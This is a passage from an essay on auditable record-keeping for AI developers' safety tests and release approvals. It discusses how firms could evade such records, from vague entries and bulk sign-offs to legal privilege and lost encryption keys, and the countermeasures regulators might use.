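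Outsiders with access only to public documents have already used one developer's published plan to point out an apparent gap in its safety reporting. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that promised to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no such ratings for the major models released since, although OpenAI had published results under an older framework. The watchdog says the older framework has no category for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law and that the new framework explains how its existing practices fit specific regulations.

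### Entries with nothing in them

A developer can log every test and every approval and still tell a reader almost nothing.

Vague entries are the simplest case. "Results considered, risks acceptable" is true of nearly any review meeting, though the reviewers may have thought that the attached test report explained everything. It helps to have required fields for the score, the threshold, the strongest evidence against release, and why the reviewers did not find that evidence decisive. Filling these in might take an hour per release. A knowledgeable reader still has to check for evasive answers, because software can only reject empty fields.

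Officers can also approve releases in bulk. If the log shows 40 approvals with one officer's key in ten minutes, the officer spent an average of 15 seconds signing each. This may be innocent, because a committee may have discussed all 40 beforehand and left the signing until the end. The checker can look for minutes of that meeting and for signs that the officer opened the files. If the regulator set a minimum reading time, officers would leave documents open on their screens. Interviewing the officer about two or three approvals picked at random works better and would take both sides an afternoon.

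Sometimes people make a decision in conversation and write down only the conclusion. This is normal in any company, because talking is faster than writing and most conversations don't need a record. Korbak's account of his dismissal shows how little written evidence this can leave for outsiders. He wrote that OpenAI gave him the reason verbally, without details, and that "nothing was put in writing" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI says it had investigated thoroughly.

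For release decisions, each committee member could submit a short signed opinion before the meeting. If two members objected and the log then recorded unanimous approval, the entry would look odd. Each opinion would take perhaps half an hour to write. Members who want to avoid a record could still agree on their opinions by telephone beforehand.

Legal privilege is harder to deal with because it has a legitimate purpose. A company that fears a lawsuit after an incident has good reason to seek private advice, and US law generally protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice from courts and regulators. If lawyers commission the review of C, the log may contain a valid hash of a report that no outsider is allowed to open. Even with METR's unusually deep access, Anthropic can have privileged material removed from METR's reports, although METR can say publicly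 whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Privilege covers communications with the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so the rule can require the scores, transcripts and approval to exist as ordinary records before any lawyer comments on them. The developer can also list each document it withholds, with a date, an author and a general subject, as parties to US lawsuits often do. If the number of withheld documents rose from two for the previous model to 40 for C, an auditor would know where to ask questions. A judge or neutral lawyer would have to read any disputed documents, which is slow and expensive.

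Finally, the developer can encrypt its records and lose the decryption keys. Every hash and countersignature remains valid, but nobody can read the records. Keys do get lost by accident, and companies sometimes destroy them deliberately to erase personal data, a practice called crypto-shredding that Kamimura recommends supporting. The developer should encrypt names separately from scores, so that it can erase a person's name and keep the test scores. It can also split a spare key between itself and an outside party.

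A quarterly drill would reveal losses early. If a tenth of the old records were unreadable, opening 20 at random would take a morning and have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. The regulator also has to set a retention period, because records can expire on schedule before anyone asks for them. For requests to AI systems, the CAP-SRP proposal suggests keeping records for six months to five years, depending on the level of assurance.

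### Whether staff would stop writing candidly

All of these measures rely on people putting more on the record. An engineer who knows that a regulator might read a message in five years might not write "I think this model is dangerous and we're kidding ourselves". The engineer would raise the doubt by phone instead, and the log would contain a careful, less informative paragraph. This is the best argument against logging everything, because early, badly phrased doubts are often the most useful evidence of what a company knew.

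No one appears to have measured this effect at an AI developer. The dispute at OpenAI was about firings, not logs, but it suggests that staff pay attention to how a company might use information against them. The three researchers wrote that the company's statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

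A permanent record can also protect the person who writes it. Engadget reports that one of the three, Jasmine Wang, says she told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email. A dated note that neither side could alter would have supported her account if it was accurate. But while auditors can use such records to reconstruct a decision, managers can also use them to find out who spoke to whom, so employees will reasonably ask who may open the log and on what grounds.

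The sensible compromise is to log tests and decisions in full and leave out drafts, chats and brainstorming. Staff could submit a sealed objection by keeping the text themselves and logging only a salted hash of it. The developer could not delete the objection, and the employee could decide later whether to show it to a regulator. Some valuable doubts would go unrecorded, but a rule covering every conversation would probably capture fewer of them.

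### Which tactics the techniques can stop

The table runs from the tactics that technical measures handle best to those they barely affect:

| Tactic | What the techniques can do |
|---|---|
| Losing the keys | Split keys and regular drills prevent most losses and expose the rest |
| Logging only the best of several runs | Registration works well if outsiders control the exercises or the decryption of the weights |
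| Running a test without logging it | Key records and job matching find many such runs, but not one on an unrecorded copy of C |
| Approving in bulk | Countersigned times show the haste, though not whether anyone had read the files earlier |
| Relabelling tests or granting exemptions | Signatures show who chose the label or the exemption, and a person must judge whether it was justified |
| Hiding behind legal privilege | The log shows that a document exists and when it appeared |
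| Writing vague entries | Software can insist on a number, but not on a reason |
| Deciding in unrecorded conversations | Almost nothing |

For the last three, a regulator would get more from an experienced investigator who can question staff than from another layer of hashes. The log would also help the investigator, because staff find it harder to evade questions when the questioner already knows which tests they ran, what the scores were and who signed.
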